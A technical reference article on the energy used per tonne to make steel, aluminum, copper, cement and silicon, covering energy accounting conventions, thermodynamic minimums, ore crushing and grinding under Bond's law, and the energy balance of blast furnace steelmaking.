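# Energy Intensity of Steel, Aluminum, Copper, Cement and Silicon Production

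## What energy per tonne measures

Machines, power plants and buildings consist largely of steel, cement, aluminum and copper, while solar cells and chips use silicon. None of these materials occurs naturally in bulk in usable form, and making them from rock takes a great deal of energy. A material's energy intensity is the energy that producers use per tonne of product.

Energy per tonne affects fuel bills and emissions. More speculatively, it would also help determine how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If machines did all physical and mental work, including building more machines, growth would not have to wait for more workers, but the material for each new machine would still have to be mined, smelted and refined. That work would take power, and the generators supplying it are also made of steel, aluminum, copper, cement and silicon. The same loop already exists on a smaller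 scale, since power grids need metal and metalworks need power. *A key feedback loop*, a 2024 paper on electrifying metals production, describes this coupling as "inherent and central" to the shift away from fossil fuels.

The five materials are produced in very different tonnages. The steel figures come from *World Steel in Figures*, the yearly statistics of the World Steel Association (worldsteel). Figures for the other four come from separate chapters of the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Mineral commodity summaries 2026*: Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026), Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), Hatfield's *Cement* (2026) and Schnebele's *Silicon* (2026). The USGS figures for 2025 are estimates.

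| Material | World output in 2025 (million tonnes) | What the tonnage covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 3,800 | All cement that hardens with water |
| Steel | 1,849 | Crude steel, from ore and from scrap |
| Aluminum | 74 | New metal from smelters, without recycled metal |
| Copper | 29 | Refined metal, some of it from scrap; mine output was 23 |
| Silicon | 4.6 | Silicon metal, without US output |

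Another 5.0 million tonnes of silicon went into ferrosilicon, an iron alloy that steelworks and foundries use. Production of polysilicon, the highly purified silicon metal needed for solar cells and chips, is smaller still. China's Silicon Industry Association counted 1.319 million tonnes of Chinese output in 2025, according to SunSirs' *China's Polysilicon Market Expected to Maintain Stable Operations in the Short Term* (2026). Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025) gives China 93.5% of world output in 2024. If that share held in 2025, the world total was about 1.4 million tonnes, which agrees with the estimate in Thunder Said Energy's *Global polysilicon production capacity*.

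### Counting the energy

The usual unit is the gigajoule (GJ), which is a billion joules, or roughly the heat from burning 34 kg of good coal. One gigajoule per tonne equals one megajoule per kilogram. Electricity is more often measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), and 1 MWh is 3.6 GJ.

Every figure depends on its system boundary, the list of process steps whose energy the compiler counts. For example, the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* gives two values for the electrolysis that turns alumina (aluminum oxide) into metal. The DC value covers only the direct current that flows through the cells. The AC value adds the losses in converting grid power to direct current and the energy used by auxiliary equipment such as pollution control. Neither value includes mining the bauxite, making the carbon anodes, or casting the liquid aluminum after it leaves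 the cell. The institute warns that the data are unsuitable for life-cycle assessment, which needs all of those steps.

The share of energy that a narrow boundary leaves out varies with the material. For steel it is modest. In May 2026, worldsteel put mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials at about 10% of the total energy for steel from a blast furnace, and about 5% for steel from an electric arc furnace, which mostly melts scrap. For copper it can be much larger. *Regional patterns of global industrial energy demands* (Kerekeš, Burdack and colleagues, 2025), a dataset on heavy industry in 16 world regions, assigns the crushing and grinding of copper ore to the mining industry and leaves it out. At an ore grade of 0.5%, producing a tonne of copper requires crushing at least 200 tonnes of rock, so this choice excludes a large part of the energy used to produce copper.

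Energy per tonne also depends on how by-products are counted. A blast furnace gives off a combustible gas that a steelworks can use elsewhere. *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000), a study for the US Department of Energy, subtracts the energy of that gas, about 5.5 GJ per tonne of molten iron. This credit reduces the study's lowest figure for molten iron from about 15 to 9.8 GJ per tonne.

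Electricity causes the most confusion. Final energy is energy as the plant receives it. Primary energy is energy at its source, which for electricity includes the heat lost in generating it. A tonne of aluminum that needs 14 MWh of electricity in the smelter uses 14 × 3.6, or about 50 GJ, of final energy. If the power station turns 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity, the primary energy is 50 / 0.40, or about 125 GJ. Both figures are correct, so a source that doesn't state which one it uses leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 2.5, which is more than most real differences between plants.

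When electricity comes from sunlight or wind, no fuel is burned, so its primary energy depends on the accounting method. The UN Statistics Division's *Concepts and Definitions* distinguishes two. The "physical energy content" method counts the actual energy of the primary form, which for solar power is the electricity itself. The "partial substitution" method counts the fuel that a thermal power station would have burned to make the same electricity. In an example from Our World in Data, 100 TWh (100 million MWh) of solar electricity counts as 100 TWh by physical content and 250 TWh by substitution, while the same amount of coal power counts as 300 TWh either way. The tonne of aluminum above could thus appear in the literature at 50, 125 or 150 GJ. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses physical content, as it explains in *Understanding and using the energy balance*.

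Final energy is the more useful measure for an economy that runs on solar panels, because panels deliver electricity without the heat losses of a power station. Comparing the primary energy in a panel's materials with the electricity the panel delivers would make the panel look 2.5 times as energy-intensive as it is. However, final energy counts a gigajoule of coal as equal to a gigajoule of electricity, although a coal plant needs two and a half or three gigajoules of coal to make one of electricity. This makes a smelter on coal power look better than it should beside a blast furnace. The choice of heating value for fuels makes a smaller difference. The IEA uses the net value, which leaves out the heat of condensing the water vapor in the exhaust, and for natural gas the gross value is about a tenth higher.

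Embodied energy, the widest measure, is all the energy used to make a material or machine, from raw resources to finished product. For an electric motor, it includes the energy used to mine and smelt the copper ore, draw the wire and wind the coils. Databases usually report embodied energy as primary energy, so their figures are often well above those from plant surveys of the same industry.

### The least energy that physics allows

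The thermodynamic minimum of a process is the least energy that any technology could use to turn given raw materials into a given product. For iron, aluminum and silicon, most of this minimum goes into reduction, the chemical removal of oxygen. These elements occur in nature bound to oxygen, and removing it takes as much energy as was released when they combined. Copper differs because most of its ore is a sulfide, and burning off the sulfur releases heat. Cement making drives carbon dioxide out of limestone and reduces no metal.

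Iron shows how to read the minimum from a reaction. The purest common ore is hematite, Fe₂O₃, and reduction splits it into metal and oxygen:

Fe₂O₃ → 2 Fe + 1½ O₂

At room temperature, the enthalpy of this reaction is 824 kilojoules per mole of Fe₂O₃, and the Gibbs energy is 742. The enthalpy is the total energy difference between the products and the raw material at constant pressure. The Gibbs energy is the part that must be supplied as work, for instance as electricity. The remaining 82 kilojoules can flow in as heat from the surroundings, without using fuel or electricity. This is possible because the reaction releases a gas from a solid, and gas molecules are far more disordered than atoms in a crystal.

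One mole of Fe₂O₃ yields 111.7 grams of iron, so a tonne of iron takes about 8,950 moles. Multiplying by the enthalpy and Gibbs energy per mole gives 7.4 and 6.6 GJ per tonne, respectively. The Gibbs value is the minimum for an ideal electrical process. Furnaces do not draw useful heat from cool air, so the enthalpy is the fairer benchmark for them.

Fruehan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same number by a different calculation. Reducing pure ore at room temperature, heating the iron to its melting point and melting it takes 8.62 GJ per tonne. Heating and melting pure scrap takes 1.27 GJ. The difference, 7.35 GJ, is the energy needed to remove the oxygen, which is 85% of the total for steel from ore.

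The two totals also show that the minimum energy depends on the starting material and the product. Scrap needs so little because the energy for reduction was used when the metal was first made; Fruehan and colleagues describe it as carrying "invested" energy. In a fast-growing economy where the stock of machines doubles every few years or faster, worn-out machines can supply only a small part of the metal for new ones, so most of it has to come from ore, which has the higher minimum.

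### Why real plants use more

Kerekeš and colleagues compared the energy that heavy industry used in 2018 with two benchmarks, the best available technology and the thermodynamic minimum. Across the five industries they studied (metals, minerals, paper and chemicals), regional averages were 1.2 to 2.2 times the best-technology benchmark and 2.0 to 5.8 times the minimum. So even the best equipment uses well over the thermodynamic minimum, for four main reasons.

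Heat losses are the most familiar kind. Furnace walls radiate heat, exhaust gas and slag carry it away, and hot products cool before the next step. Hot rolling, which presses steel slabs into sheet, is an extreme case. According to Fruehan and colleagues, the pressing itself needs about 0.03 GJ per tonne, but mills used 2.0 to 2.4 GJ. Most of that went into reheating slabs that had cooled since casting, and sending them to the mill while still hot would save about 80% of the rolling energy.

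Running a process faster also takes more energy per tonne. A process using exactly its minimum energy would make no product, because it would have no net push in the forward direction. An electrolysis cell, for example, needs extra voltage to drive a useful current, and the extra energy ends up as heat. A plant can save energy by running its cells at a lower current, but then it needs more cells for the same output, and making the steel, carbon and copper in them also takes energy. People trying to grow an economy as fast as possible would have reason to run equipment hard and accept a higher energy intensity.

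Dilute ores raise the energy needed to produce a metal far more than they raise the thermodynamic minimum. Even if the copper in a 0.5% ore were scattered atom by atom through the rock, the minimum energy to gather it would be well under 1 GJ per tonne of copper. In practice, a mine has to break 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, finely enough to free the mineral grains, and nearly all the energy of breaking becomes heat. The review *The Materials Science behind Sustainable Metals and Alloys* puts the efficiency of extraction (the minimum energy divided by the energy actually used) below 10% for most metals but much higher for iron and aluminum. This is probably partly because iron and aluminum come from rich ores.

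Purification takes a lot of energy for a similar reason, since the whole batch must go through the process to remove a tiny mass of impurities. Silicon metal is 98 to 99% pure, and polysilicon is more than 99.999% pure. Thunder Said Energy describes the common Siemens process, in which the plant turns the metal into a gas and then deposits pure silicon from the gas at 600 to 1,100 °C for 80 to 110 hours. Keeping a reactor hot for about four days uses far more energy than removing the 1 or 2% of impurities requires in theory.

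### Who collects the figures

Industry associations have the most detailed data because their members run the plants, but they depend on what members choose to report. worldsteel gives an average of 20.95 GJ per tonne of crude steel for 2024. Its data came from 93 companies and associations that produced 51% of the world's steel, and only 75 of them reported on any of its 19 sustainability indicators, which include energy intensity. Multiplying the average by world output of 1,887 million tonnes gives about 40 billion GJ a year, but that total assumes that the missing half of the industry resembles the half that reported. That assumption may well be wrong. If companies that measure and disclose their energy use are better run, as is plausible, the true average is higher. The average also combines steel made from ore with steel made from scrap, so it doesn't represent the energy intensity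 of either.

The International Aluminium Institute also relies on voluntary reports, but for China and the world as a whole it uses estimates or sources outside the industry. China made about 45 of the 74 million tonnes of new aluminum in 2025, according to Merrill, so these estimates and outside sources cover most of the world's production.

Life-cycle databases cover every production step from raw material to factory gate, so they are the natural source for embodied energy. worldsteel has kept one since 1995, and it now covers 17 steel products. Producers still supply the plant data, so doubts about who reports remain despite the wider boundary.

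National statistics are meant to cover every producer. Governments report energy use by industry, and the IEA compiles the reports into energy balances, but only for broad groups such as "non-ferrous metals". Kerekeš and colleagues compared these balances with output and found some that could not be right. The balances listed about 70 million GJ for India's non-ferrous metals industry in 2018, but the metal it made would have needed 205 million GJ even with the best technology, and a single Indian producer, Hindalco, had used about 270 million GJ in 2017. A few regional industries appeared to use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum, which is impossible. The likely cause is poor reporting. In about half of the 159 countries they examined, between 30% and 100% of industrial energy was recorded as "not elsewhere specified". Countries that use a lot of energy mostly report better. Where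 the ratio of energy use to the benchmark was below 1, Kerekeš and colleagues replaced it with the average of the other regions, so the published ratios for those regions are informed guesses.

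## Crushing and grinding ore

Copper, gold and nickel minerals mostly occur as small grains scattered through worthless rock. The grains in a copper ore are commonly a few hundredths to a few tenths of a millimeter across, and they can't be separated from the rock while they are locked inside larger stones. A plant beside the mine therefore crushes and grinds all the rock to roughly the size of the grains. Engineers call this process comminution.

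The next step, flotation, sets the target particle size for grinding. Air bubbles rise through a tank of ground ore and water, and chemicals make the metal-bearing particles stick to the bubbles. Conventional flotation works well on particles of 15 to 100 micrometers (µm, thousandths of a millimeter) and recovers much less outside that range, according to Foggiatto and Chandramohan's *Beyond SAG milling*.

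### From the blast to the flotation tank

Explosives first break the ore into blocks. A primary crusher, in which a heavy steel cone gyrates inside a steel bowl, then squeezes the blocks into pieces 10 to 17 cm across. After that, plants take one of two main routes. *Trade-Off Realities in HPGR vs. SAG Milling* (Lovatt, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares two gold mines in Western Australia that treat similarly hard rock by different routes.

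The Gruyere mine uses a semi-autogenous (SAG) mill, a rotating drum 11 m in diameter with a 15 MW drive. The drum lifts steel balls and lumps of ore and drops them on the rest of the load, so the ore does part of the grinding. The Tropicana mine uses a second crusher and then high-pressure grinding rolls, a pair of rolls 2 m in diameter that squeeze a bed of rock between them. Both mines finish grinding in ball mills, drums filled with smaller steel balls, ore and water. Cyclones spin out the coarse particles and send them back for another pass.

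The table gives average electricity use from 2020 to 2022, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) as delivered per tonne of ore.

| Step | Tropicana (roller press) | Gruyere (SAG mill) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary crusher | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second crusher | 0.3 | – |
| Roller press | 2.5 | – |
| SAG and ball mills | 16.1 | 22.4 |
| Auxiliary equipment | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Size that 80% of the product passes | 74 µm | 159 µm |

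The primary crusher uses about 1% of the total energy, and almost all the rest goes into breaking pieces that are already small. Many copper plants add a regrinding step. They float the ore at a fairly coarse size, collect the particles that are part copper mineral and part rock, and grind only those to 20 to 40 µm. Regrinding takes a lot of energy per tonne, but only a small fraction of the ore goes through it.

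### Bond's law

In 1952 Fred Bond, an engineer at the US equipment maker Allis-Chalmers, published the formula that plant designers still use:

W = 10 · Wi · (1/√P − 1/√F)

W is the electrical energy in kWh per tonne of ore. F and P are the feed and product sizes in µm, each measured as the screen opening that 80% of the material passes through. Wi, the work index, measures how hard the ore is to grind. It equals the energy needed to reduce a tonne of very large pieces to 100 µm, because 1/√F is then close to zero and 10/√P is 1.

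Grinding an ore with a work index of 14 kWh/t from a feed size of 10,000 µm (1 cm) to a product size of 150 µm takes 10 × 14 × (1/√150 − 1/√10,000) = 10.0 kWh per tonne of ore, or 0.036 GJ. At an ore grade of 0.5%, this is at least 2,000 kWh per tonne of copper.

With the same ore and feed, the energy climbs steeply as the product gets finer:

| Product size (µm) | Energy (kWh per tonne of ore) |
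|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 10.0 |
| 75 | 14.8 |
| 30 | 24.2 |

According to 911Metallurgist's summary, Bond justified the square root in his law by assuming that useful energy is proportional to the length of new crack. The surface area in a given volume of rock is inversely proportional to particle size, and he took crack length to be proportional to the square root of that area. His law therefore lies between two older ones. Rittinger's law makes energy proportional to new surface area, so each halving of particle size takes twice as much energy as the one before. Kick's law requires the same energy for every halving.

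Bond's law is only an approximation. The work index changes with product size, so laboratories measure it close to the size the plant will need, as 911Metallurgist explains. Morrell's later equation, set out in *HPGR vs SAG MILLS* (2016), replaces Bond's fixed exponent of 0.5 with one that varies with particle size and is close to 0.3 for fine particles. Grinding a 750 µm feed to 75 µm instead of 150 µm takes about 75% more energy under Bond's law and about 60% more under Morrell's.

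Real mills can also use much more energy than Bond's law gives. The law gives 14 kWh per tonne for Gruyere, based on a ball-mill work index of 18.3, a feed size of about 105,000 µm and the average product size, but the mills used 22.4. Part of the gap arises because large pieces of this ore are harder to break than the index for fine grinding implies, and part because a SAG mill breaks hard lumps inefficiently.

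### Why the efficiency figure depends on the definition

Less than 1% of the energy that goes into a mill creates new surface, and the rest becomes heat, noise and vibration, according to *Trapping and Fracture of Particles in Three-Sphere Ball-Milling Collisions* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A rough calculation shows why the share is so small. Splitting a mineral takes about 1 joule per square meter of new surface. A tonne of rock in smooth 150 µm grains has about 15,000 square meters of surface, so the minimum is about 15 kilojoules. The mill in the worked example used 36,000 kilojoules. Real powder has far more surface because it contains a lot of dust and its grains are rough, but even ten times as much surface would bring the share to only 0.4%.

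Estimates of energy efficiency on this basis vary with the method of breaking. Sadrai's University of British Columbia thesis, *High velocity impact fragmentation and the energy efficiency of comminution*, gives typical values of 1 to 2% for grinding, 3 to 4% for crushing, 7 to 8% at best for roller presses and 13 to 20% for blasting.

No machine could get near 100% on this scale. To crack a grain, a machine has to squeeze it until the stress at some flaw reaches the breaking point. This stores elastic energy throughout the grain, as in a compressed spring, and most of that energy is lost when the grain snaps. For this reason, the German engineer Klaus Schönert proposed a different baseline, the mechanical energy needed to break single particles (Fuerstenau, 2014, *A new approach to assessing energy efficiency, grindability and HPGR technology*).

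Bradley, Hinde and Lloyd used a similar baseline in *The Determination of the Efficiency of the Milling Process*. They crushed quartz and South African gold ore slowly in a stiff testing machine and measured the energy needed per tonne of powder finer than 74 µm. By this measure, a ball mill running under the best conditions was about 80% efficient. They concluded that estimates based on surface energy were probably too low by at least a factor of ten. Industrial mills seldom run under the best conditions, so 80% overstates their usual efficiency, but it is a better guide to how much energy a redesigned plant could save than 1%, which wrongly suggests that a hundredfold improvement is possible.

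Some of the waste is avoidable, though. Fuerstenau ranks breaking single particles as the most efficient method, followed by squeezing a confined bed of particles, as roller presses do, and then tumbling a loose bed in a ball mill. Simulations by Cui and colleagues help explain why ball mills rank last. In the simulations, a steel ball struck a grain of limestone resting against a second ball. When the moving ball headed straight for the grain's center, the balls trapped the grain only if the path lay within about 50° of the line through the grain and the second ball. At wider angles the grain shot out sideways, usually without breaking. In a real mill the balls strike from all directions, and many collisions therefore break nothing.

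### Shares of mine energy and world electricity

Published figures for the share of a mine's energy used in crushing and grinding (comminution) range from about 20% to more than 50%, largely because of differences in accounting. Ballantyne, Powell and Tiang (2012), in *Proportion of Energy Attributable to Comminution*, collected data from the main Australian copper and gold producers and estimated missing values from relationships in the rest. Comminution used 52% of the mines' electricity but only 21% of their total reported energy, because trucks and loaders burn a lot of diesel. They objected that the 21% compares electricity with the heat content of fuel. When they counted only the work a diesel engine gets out of its fuel, the share rose to 36%.

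*Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets* reports that a study for the engineering company Weir Group put comminution at 25% of final energy, close to the Australian 21%. The study drew on more than 40 publications from 2007 to 2020 on copper, gold, iron ore, nickel and lithium. For copper, it also used a database of 400 mine sites, where about 45% of the energy went to the processing plant and 90% of that to grinding, so grinding took about 40% of the total. Goodbody's *Environmental technologies* quotes a much higher figure from an industry coalition, 53% for a typical metal mine. This nearly matches the Australian figure for comminution's share of electricity, so it may be an electricity figure mislabeled as energy.

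Estimates of the share of world electricity used for crushing and grinding differ even more. Ballantyne and Powell (2014), in *Benchmarking comminution energy consumption for the processing of copper and gold ores*, surveyed mines that produced 24% of the world's copper and 15% of its gold, including all Australian output. Assuming that other mines need similar energy, they estimated the share for these two metals at 0.2%. Bearman, in *Changing the Face of Comminution*, cites Morrell's 2023 estimate of 0.6% for hard-rock mining and just over 1% for all mining. Goodbody gives up to 4% of world electricity. Cui and colleagues also give "up to 4%", but of industrial electricity, which is less than half of the world total.

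Weir's estimate is much higher than Morrell's because its study put comminution at about 1% of the world's total energy use, while Morrell's 1% is a share of electricity. Bearman treats the two as agreeing. The study assigns 12 billion GJ a year to hard-rock mining, and a quarter of that is about 830 TWh, or nearly 3% of world electricity. At 20 kWh per tonne, that would grind about 40 billion tonnes of ore a year, several times what the world's metal mines dig up.

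The 12 billion GJ figure is probably too high as well. *Global energy consumption of the mineral mining industry* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2023) adds up the energy used to mine 59 minerals and puts the total at 1.7% of the world's final energy, about half the share that 12 billion GJ represents. Applying Weir's 25% to this lower total gives about 2% of world electricity. Morrell's 1% fits the tonnage of ore better than the higher estimates, which may also include cement grinding.

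### Ores that need little grinding

High-grade iron ore and bauxite need far less crushing and grinding, because the wanted mineral makes up most of the rock. In the Weir study, hematite mines used less than 0.15 GJ per tonne of ore, 90% of it diesel for trucks and other vehicles. The other 10%, about 4 kWh of electricity, mostly ran crushers and conveyors. A tonne of iron needs only about 1.6 tonnes of such ore, or roughly 7 kWh of this electricity.

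Magnetite ores often contain much less iron than hematite ores, and the iron is in fine grains, so plants have to grind the ore before magnets can separate the grains. Processing magnetite used 0.23 GJ of electricity per tonne of ore shipped, about 15 times as much as processing hematite.

Bauxite miners usually only crush the ore and sometimes wash out clay. The refinery then grinds it so that it dissolves faster in caustic soda. This grinding adds little to the energy intensity of aluminum because bauxite is fairly soft and only four or five tonnes yield a tonne of metal.

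### What newer equipment saves

Roller presses have the best operating record among the alternatives to SAG mills. At the Cerro Verde copper mine in Peru, a roller press followed by ball mills used 13% less energy than a SAG and ball mill system, according to Fuerstenau. The saving appears larger at the two Australian mines. Tropicana used 7% less electricity than Gruyere while grinding much finer. By Bond's law, grinding Gruyere's product down to 74 µm would take another 6 or 7 kWh per tonne, which would make Tropicana's electricity use about a quarter lower than Gruyere's. Roller presses lose their advantage when making very fine powder, so plants still put ball mills after them. They also need more conveyors and screens, which partly explains Tropicana's higher auxiliary use.

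Forecasts for new plants predict larger energy savings. Rojas and Viljoen, analysts at the consultancy CRU, wrote in 2025 that roller presses and similar equipment could lower consumption at planned Chilean copper projects by 20 to 40%. Weir, which sells such machines, modeled a Chilean mine treating 15 million tonnes of ore a year and found that its best combination of machines used about 40% less grinding energy, according to Cape Business News' *New study by Weir highlights big energy saving opportunity in mining*. Neither figure comes from a running plant.

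Stirred mills use less energy than ball mills for fine grinding. A rotating shaft stirs small beads through the ore, so the mill does not have to lift a heavy charge of balls. Glencore Technology, which sells a stirred mill, reports 17 kWh per tonne for regrinding from 100 to 32 µm, against 24 in a ball mill. Designers can also put a stirred mill directly after a roller press and leave out the ball mill. In *Optimization of High-Pressure Grinding Roll (HPGR) Performance* (2025), a press with rolls 0.8 m in diameter used 4.57 kWh per tonne to bring ore below 1 mm, fine enough to feed a type of stirred mill called a tower mill.

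Replacing SAG mills also saves steel. Gruyere wears out about 9,800 tonnes of grinding balls a year on 8.5 million tonnes of ore, or more than 1 kg per tonne. At worldsteel's average energy intensity for crude steel, making the balls takes about 0.024 GJ per tonne of ore, equal to 30% of the final energy the mills use as electricity.

Grinding less rock, or grinding it less finely, may save more energy than any change of mill. Ballantyne and Powell found that ore grade affected the grinding energy per tonne of metal more than ore hardness, grind size or circuit efficiency, and therefore recommended removing waste rock before the mills. Ore sorters do this with sensors on conveyors or shovels that detect low-grade rock. Coarse-particle flotation uses redesigned cells that can recover larger particles, so the ore needs less grinding. In the worked example, grinding to 300 µm instead of 150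 µm would cut grinding energy by a third. Foggiatto and Chandramohan estimated that sorting and coarse flotation could save up to 40%, but sorting works only in deposits where rich and poor rock lie in separate patches large enough for the sensors to tell apart.

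## Steel from iron ore and coal

Oxygen converters made 69.4% of the world's steel in 2025, according to worldsteel. Most of the metal in them came from iron ore smelted in blast furnaces. Their share was 89.4% in China but 28.7% in the United States, where most mills melt scrap. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* (2025) gives an energy intensity of 23.88 GJ per tonne of crude steel for the blast furnace route in 2024, compared with 20.95 GJ for all routes together.

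### From ore to slab

Most iron ore reaches the steelworks as fine grains, which would block the flow of gas through a furnace. A sinter plant mixes them with limestone and coke dust and burns the mixture into porous lumps on a moving grate. Some producers instead roll very fine ore into pellets and roast them.

Coke ovens heat coal to about 1,000 °C without air for most of a day. This drives off gas and tar and leaves coke, a hard, porous material that is mostly carbon.

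The blast furnace is a tall shaft that runs day and night. Conveyors load alternating layers of coke and ore at the top, and blowers force in air near the bottom. Stoves first heat this air to 1,000–1,200 °C. The coke burns where the air enters, and the hot carbon dioxide reacts with more coke to form carbon monoxide:

C + O₂ → CO₂

CO₂ + C → 2 CO

The carbon monoxide rises through the ore and removes its oxygen:

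Fe₂O₃ + 3 CO → 2 Fe + 3 CO₂

The iron melts, dissolves about 4.5% carbon and collects at the bottom. Lime from the limestone combines with the rock left in the ore to form slag, which floats on the iron.

The molten iron contains so much carbon that it would be brittle once solid. In the converter, a lance blows pure oxygen into the iron and burns most of the carbon out (2 C + O₂ → 2 CO). The reaction heats the metal by about 300 °C and melts scrap, which typically makes up 10 to 25% of the charge. After final adjustments in a ladle, a casting machine solidifies the steel into a continuous strand and cuts it into slabs.

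Two studies give the energy used in each step, counting electricity as delivered. *How resource-efficient is the global steel industry?* (Gonzalez Hernandez, Paoli and Cullen) analyzes 2010 data from 38 sites with 9% of world output. *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2007) compiles figures for an efficient plant that uses only proven technology.

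| Step | Average in 2010, with range (GJ per tonne of the step's product) | Best practice (GJ per tonne of hot-rolled steel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sinter plant | 2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | 1.9 |
| Coke ovens | 8.0 (5.0 to 12.1) | 0.8 |
| Blast furnace | 14.7 (11.6 to 21.8) | 12.2 |
| Oxygen converter | 0.2 (−0.4 to 1.9) | −0.4 |
| Ladle refining | – | 0.1 |
| Casting | – | 0.1 |
| Total up to casting | – | 14.6 |

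The blast furnace accounts for more than 80% of the best-practice total. The converter can have a negative figure because it may release more energy, as fuel gas and steam, than it takes in as electricity and oxygen. The columns' different units explain only part of the gap for coke. A tonne of steel needs less than half a tonne of coke, so the best-practice figure works out to only about 2 GJ per tonne of coke. The two studies probably also credit the gas from the coke ovens differently.

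### What coke does

Coke serves three purposes in the furnace. It supplies more than 70% of the heat, according to *Decarbonizing Steel Industry Thermal Systems* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study of heat use in steelworks. It is also the source of the carbon monoxide that removes oxygen from the ore. Finally, coke stays solid when the ore softens and melts partway down the shaft, so it holds up the material above and leaves gaps through which gas can rise and liquid iron can drip.

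Cheaper coal can do part of the first two jobs. Most modern furnaces blow powdered coal in with the hot air, and the best-practice plant injects about 125 kg per tonne of iron. But coal powder cannot hold up the charge, so every blast furnace needs some coke.

### Where the furnace's energy goes

A good modern furnace uses about 500 kg of coke and coal, containing about 15 GJ, per tonne of molten iron. The following approximate balance combines the enthalpy of iron oxide, typical temperatures and slag volumes, and the furnace gas energy from the US study by Fruehan and colleagues.

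| Energy per tonne of molten iron | GJ |
|---|---|
| **In:** coke and coal | 15.0 |
| **In:** heat in the air blast | 1.6 |
| **Out:** removing oxygen from the iron | 7.0 |
| **Out:** carbon dissolved in the iron | 1.5 |
| **Out:** heat in the molten iron | 1.3 |
| **Out:** heat in the slag | 0.5 |
| **Out:** unburned gas leaving the top | 5.5 |
| **Out:** heat in that gas, cooling water and other losses | 0.8 |

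The chemical minimum is therefore a little under half of the fuel energy, and the largest other share is in gas that could still burn. The gas contains so much fuel because, at about 900 °C, carbon monoxide can remove the last of the oxygen from iron's lowest oxide, FeO, only if it makes up at least two thirds of the carbon gases present. Higher in the shaft, the same gas removes some oxygen from fresh ore, which needs a much lower concentration, but roughly half of the carbon monoxide still leaves the furnace unburned.

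Much of the energy in the other outputs is useful too. The converter burns the carbon dissolved in the molten iron as fuel, and it also uses the iron's heat, provided the iron arrives before it cools. Most of the heat in the slag is lost because slag conducts heat poorly, which makes the heat difficult to extract quickly.

Stoves that are 85% efficient burn about 1.9 GJ of the gas to add 1.6 GJ of heat to the air blast. The furnace's net fuel use is then 15.0 − 5.5 + 1.9 = 11.4 GJ, which matches the best-practice fuel figure from Worrell and colleagues. Electricity, steam and oxygen account for the remaining 0.8 GJ of their 12.2 GJ total.

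Based on figures that Liu and colleagues cite for China, a whole steelworks gives off about 7.3 GJ of waste heat per tonne of steel. Sintering and ironmaking produce 62% of it, and the works recover only about a tenth of that share. About 60% of the total is at 100 to 300 °C, which is hot enough to heat buildings but not to generate electricity efficiently.

### Reusing the gas, and why the route needs little electricity

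Coke ovens, blast furnaces and converters produce fuel gases that typically meet more than 60% of a steelworks' energy needs, according to worldsteel. These gases heat the stoves, the coke ovens and the furnaces that reheat slabs for rolling, and the rest goes to an on-site power station. Blast furnace gas is mostly nitrogen and has about a tenth of the heating value of natural gas, so it is seldom worth piping far.

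Gas that a steelworks burns itself needs no special accounting because it reduces the fuel the works buys, but gas or electricity that the works sells does need it. worldsteel credits the works for these exports and adds to its total the energy that others used to generate the electricity it buys. The international standard for steelworks emissions, ISO's *Calculation method of carbon dioxide emission intensity from iron and steel production*, follows the same principle. Without credits, a works that sells gas to a neighboring power station would look less efficient than one that burns the gas in its own power station.

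Steelworks also flare gas, burning it in the open air when they have no use for it. Gonzalez Hernandez and colleagues report that in 2010 steelworks used only 75% of blast furnace gas, 80% of coke oven gas and 61% of converter gas. They put the annual loss at 1.7 billion GJ, or roughly 1.7 GJ for each tonne of steel made by this route.

The blast furnace route needs little electricity because carbon removes the oxygen from the ore and supplies most of the heat. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a study of Germany, gives a blast furnace 62 kWh of electricity and 5,057 kWh of coal and coke per tonne of iron. An oxygen converter needs another 18 kWh of electricity per tonne of steel. In the best-practice plant, all steps through hot rolling use about 240 kWh of electricity per tonne, excluding the electricity used to make oxygen. The smelter in the earlier aluminum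 example used 14,000 kWh of electricity per tonne.

A steelworks could generate this much electricity from its own gas. The stoves use some of the blast furnace gas, leaving about 3.6 GJ per tonne of iron, which a power station with an efficiency of 35% would turn into 350 kWh. But the steelworks in the 2010 data generated only 36% of their electricity, because they flared some gas and burned much of the rest for heat.

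The coal route needs little electricity, which is an advantage for an economy trying to build machines quickly. At 240 kWh per tonne, doubling its output would take about 310 TWh more electricity a year, or 1% of the world's present supply, even if the steelworks generated none of it themselves. The main requirement would be more coal, and so more output from mines and coke ovens.

### The average works and the best ones

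worldsteel's figure of 23.88 GJ starts with the preparation of the ore and leaves out mining. As mining and transport take about 10% of the total, including them would raise it to about 26.5 GJ. It also counts electricity as the fuel burned to generate it. The definition does not spell this out, but worldsteel's figure for scrap-based steel, 9.84 GJ, is more than three times the delivered energy that Gonzalez Hernandez and colleagues found, and only the losses in power stations could plausibly explain a gap that large.

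The energy figures come from plant data that worldsteel collects separately from its sustainability survey, which covers about half of the world's steel. worldsteel's *Climate action data collection* puts the coverage of the plant data at about 200 sites with over 22% of world output, including more than 50 works with blast furnaces. worldsteel checks the data for consistency but cannot verify them independently. Sites also report any rolling and coating lines they run, which adds 5 to 20% noise to comparisons between sites.

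The 23.88 GJ can be divided roughly as follows. The first row uses the minimum energies from Fruehan and colleagues for melting steel from 90% ore and 10% scrap. The next two rows use the best-practice figures, which here count electricity as fuel and are given per tonne of crude steel.

| Part of the average energy intensity | GJ per tonne of crude steel |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic minimum for molten steel | 7.9 |
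| Extra energy used by the best-practice plant up to casting | 7.2 |
| Best-practice rolling and finishing | 4.5 |
| Gap between the average works and best practice | 4.3 |
| Total | 23.9 |

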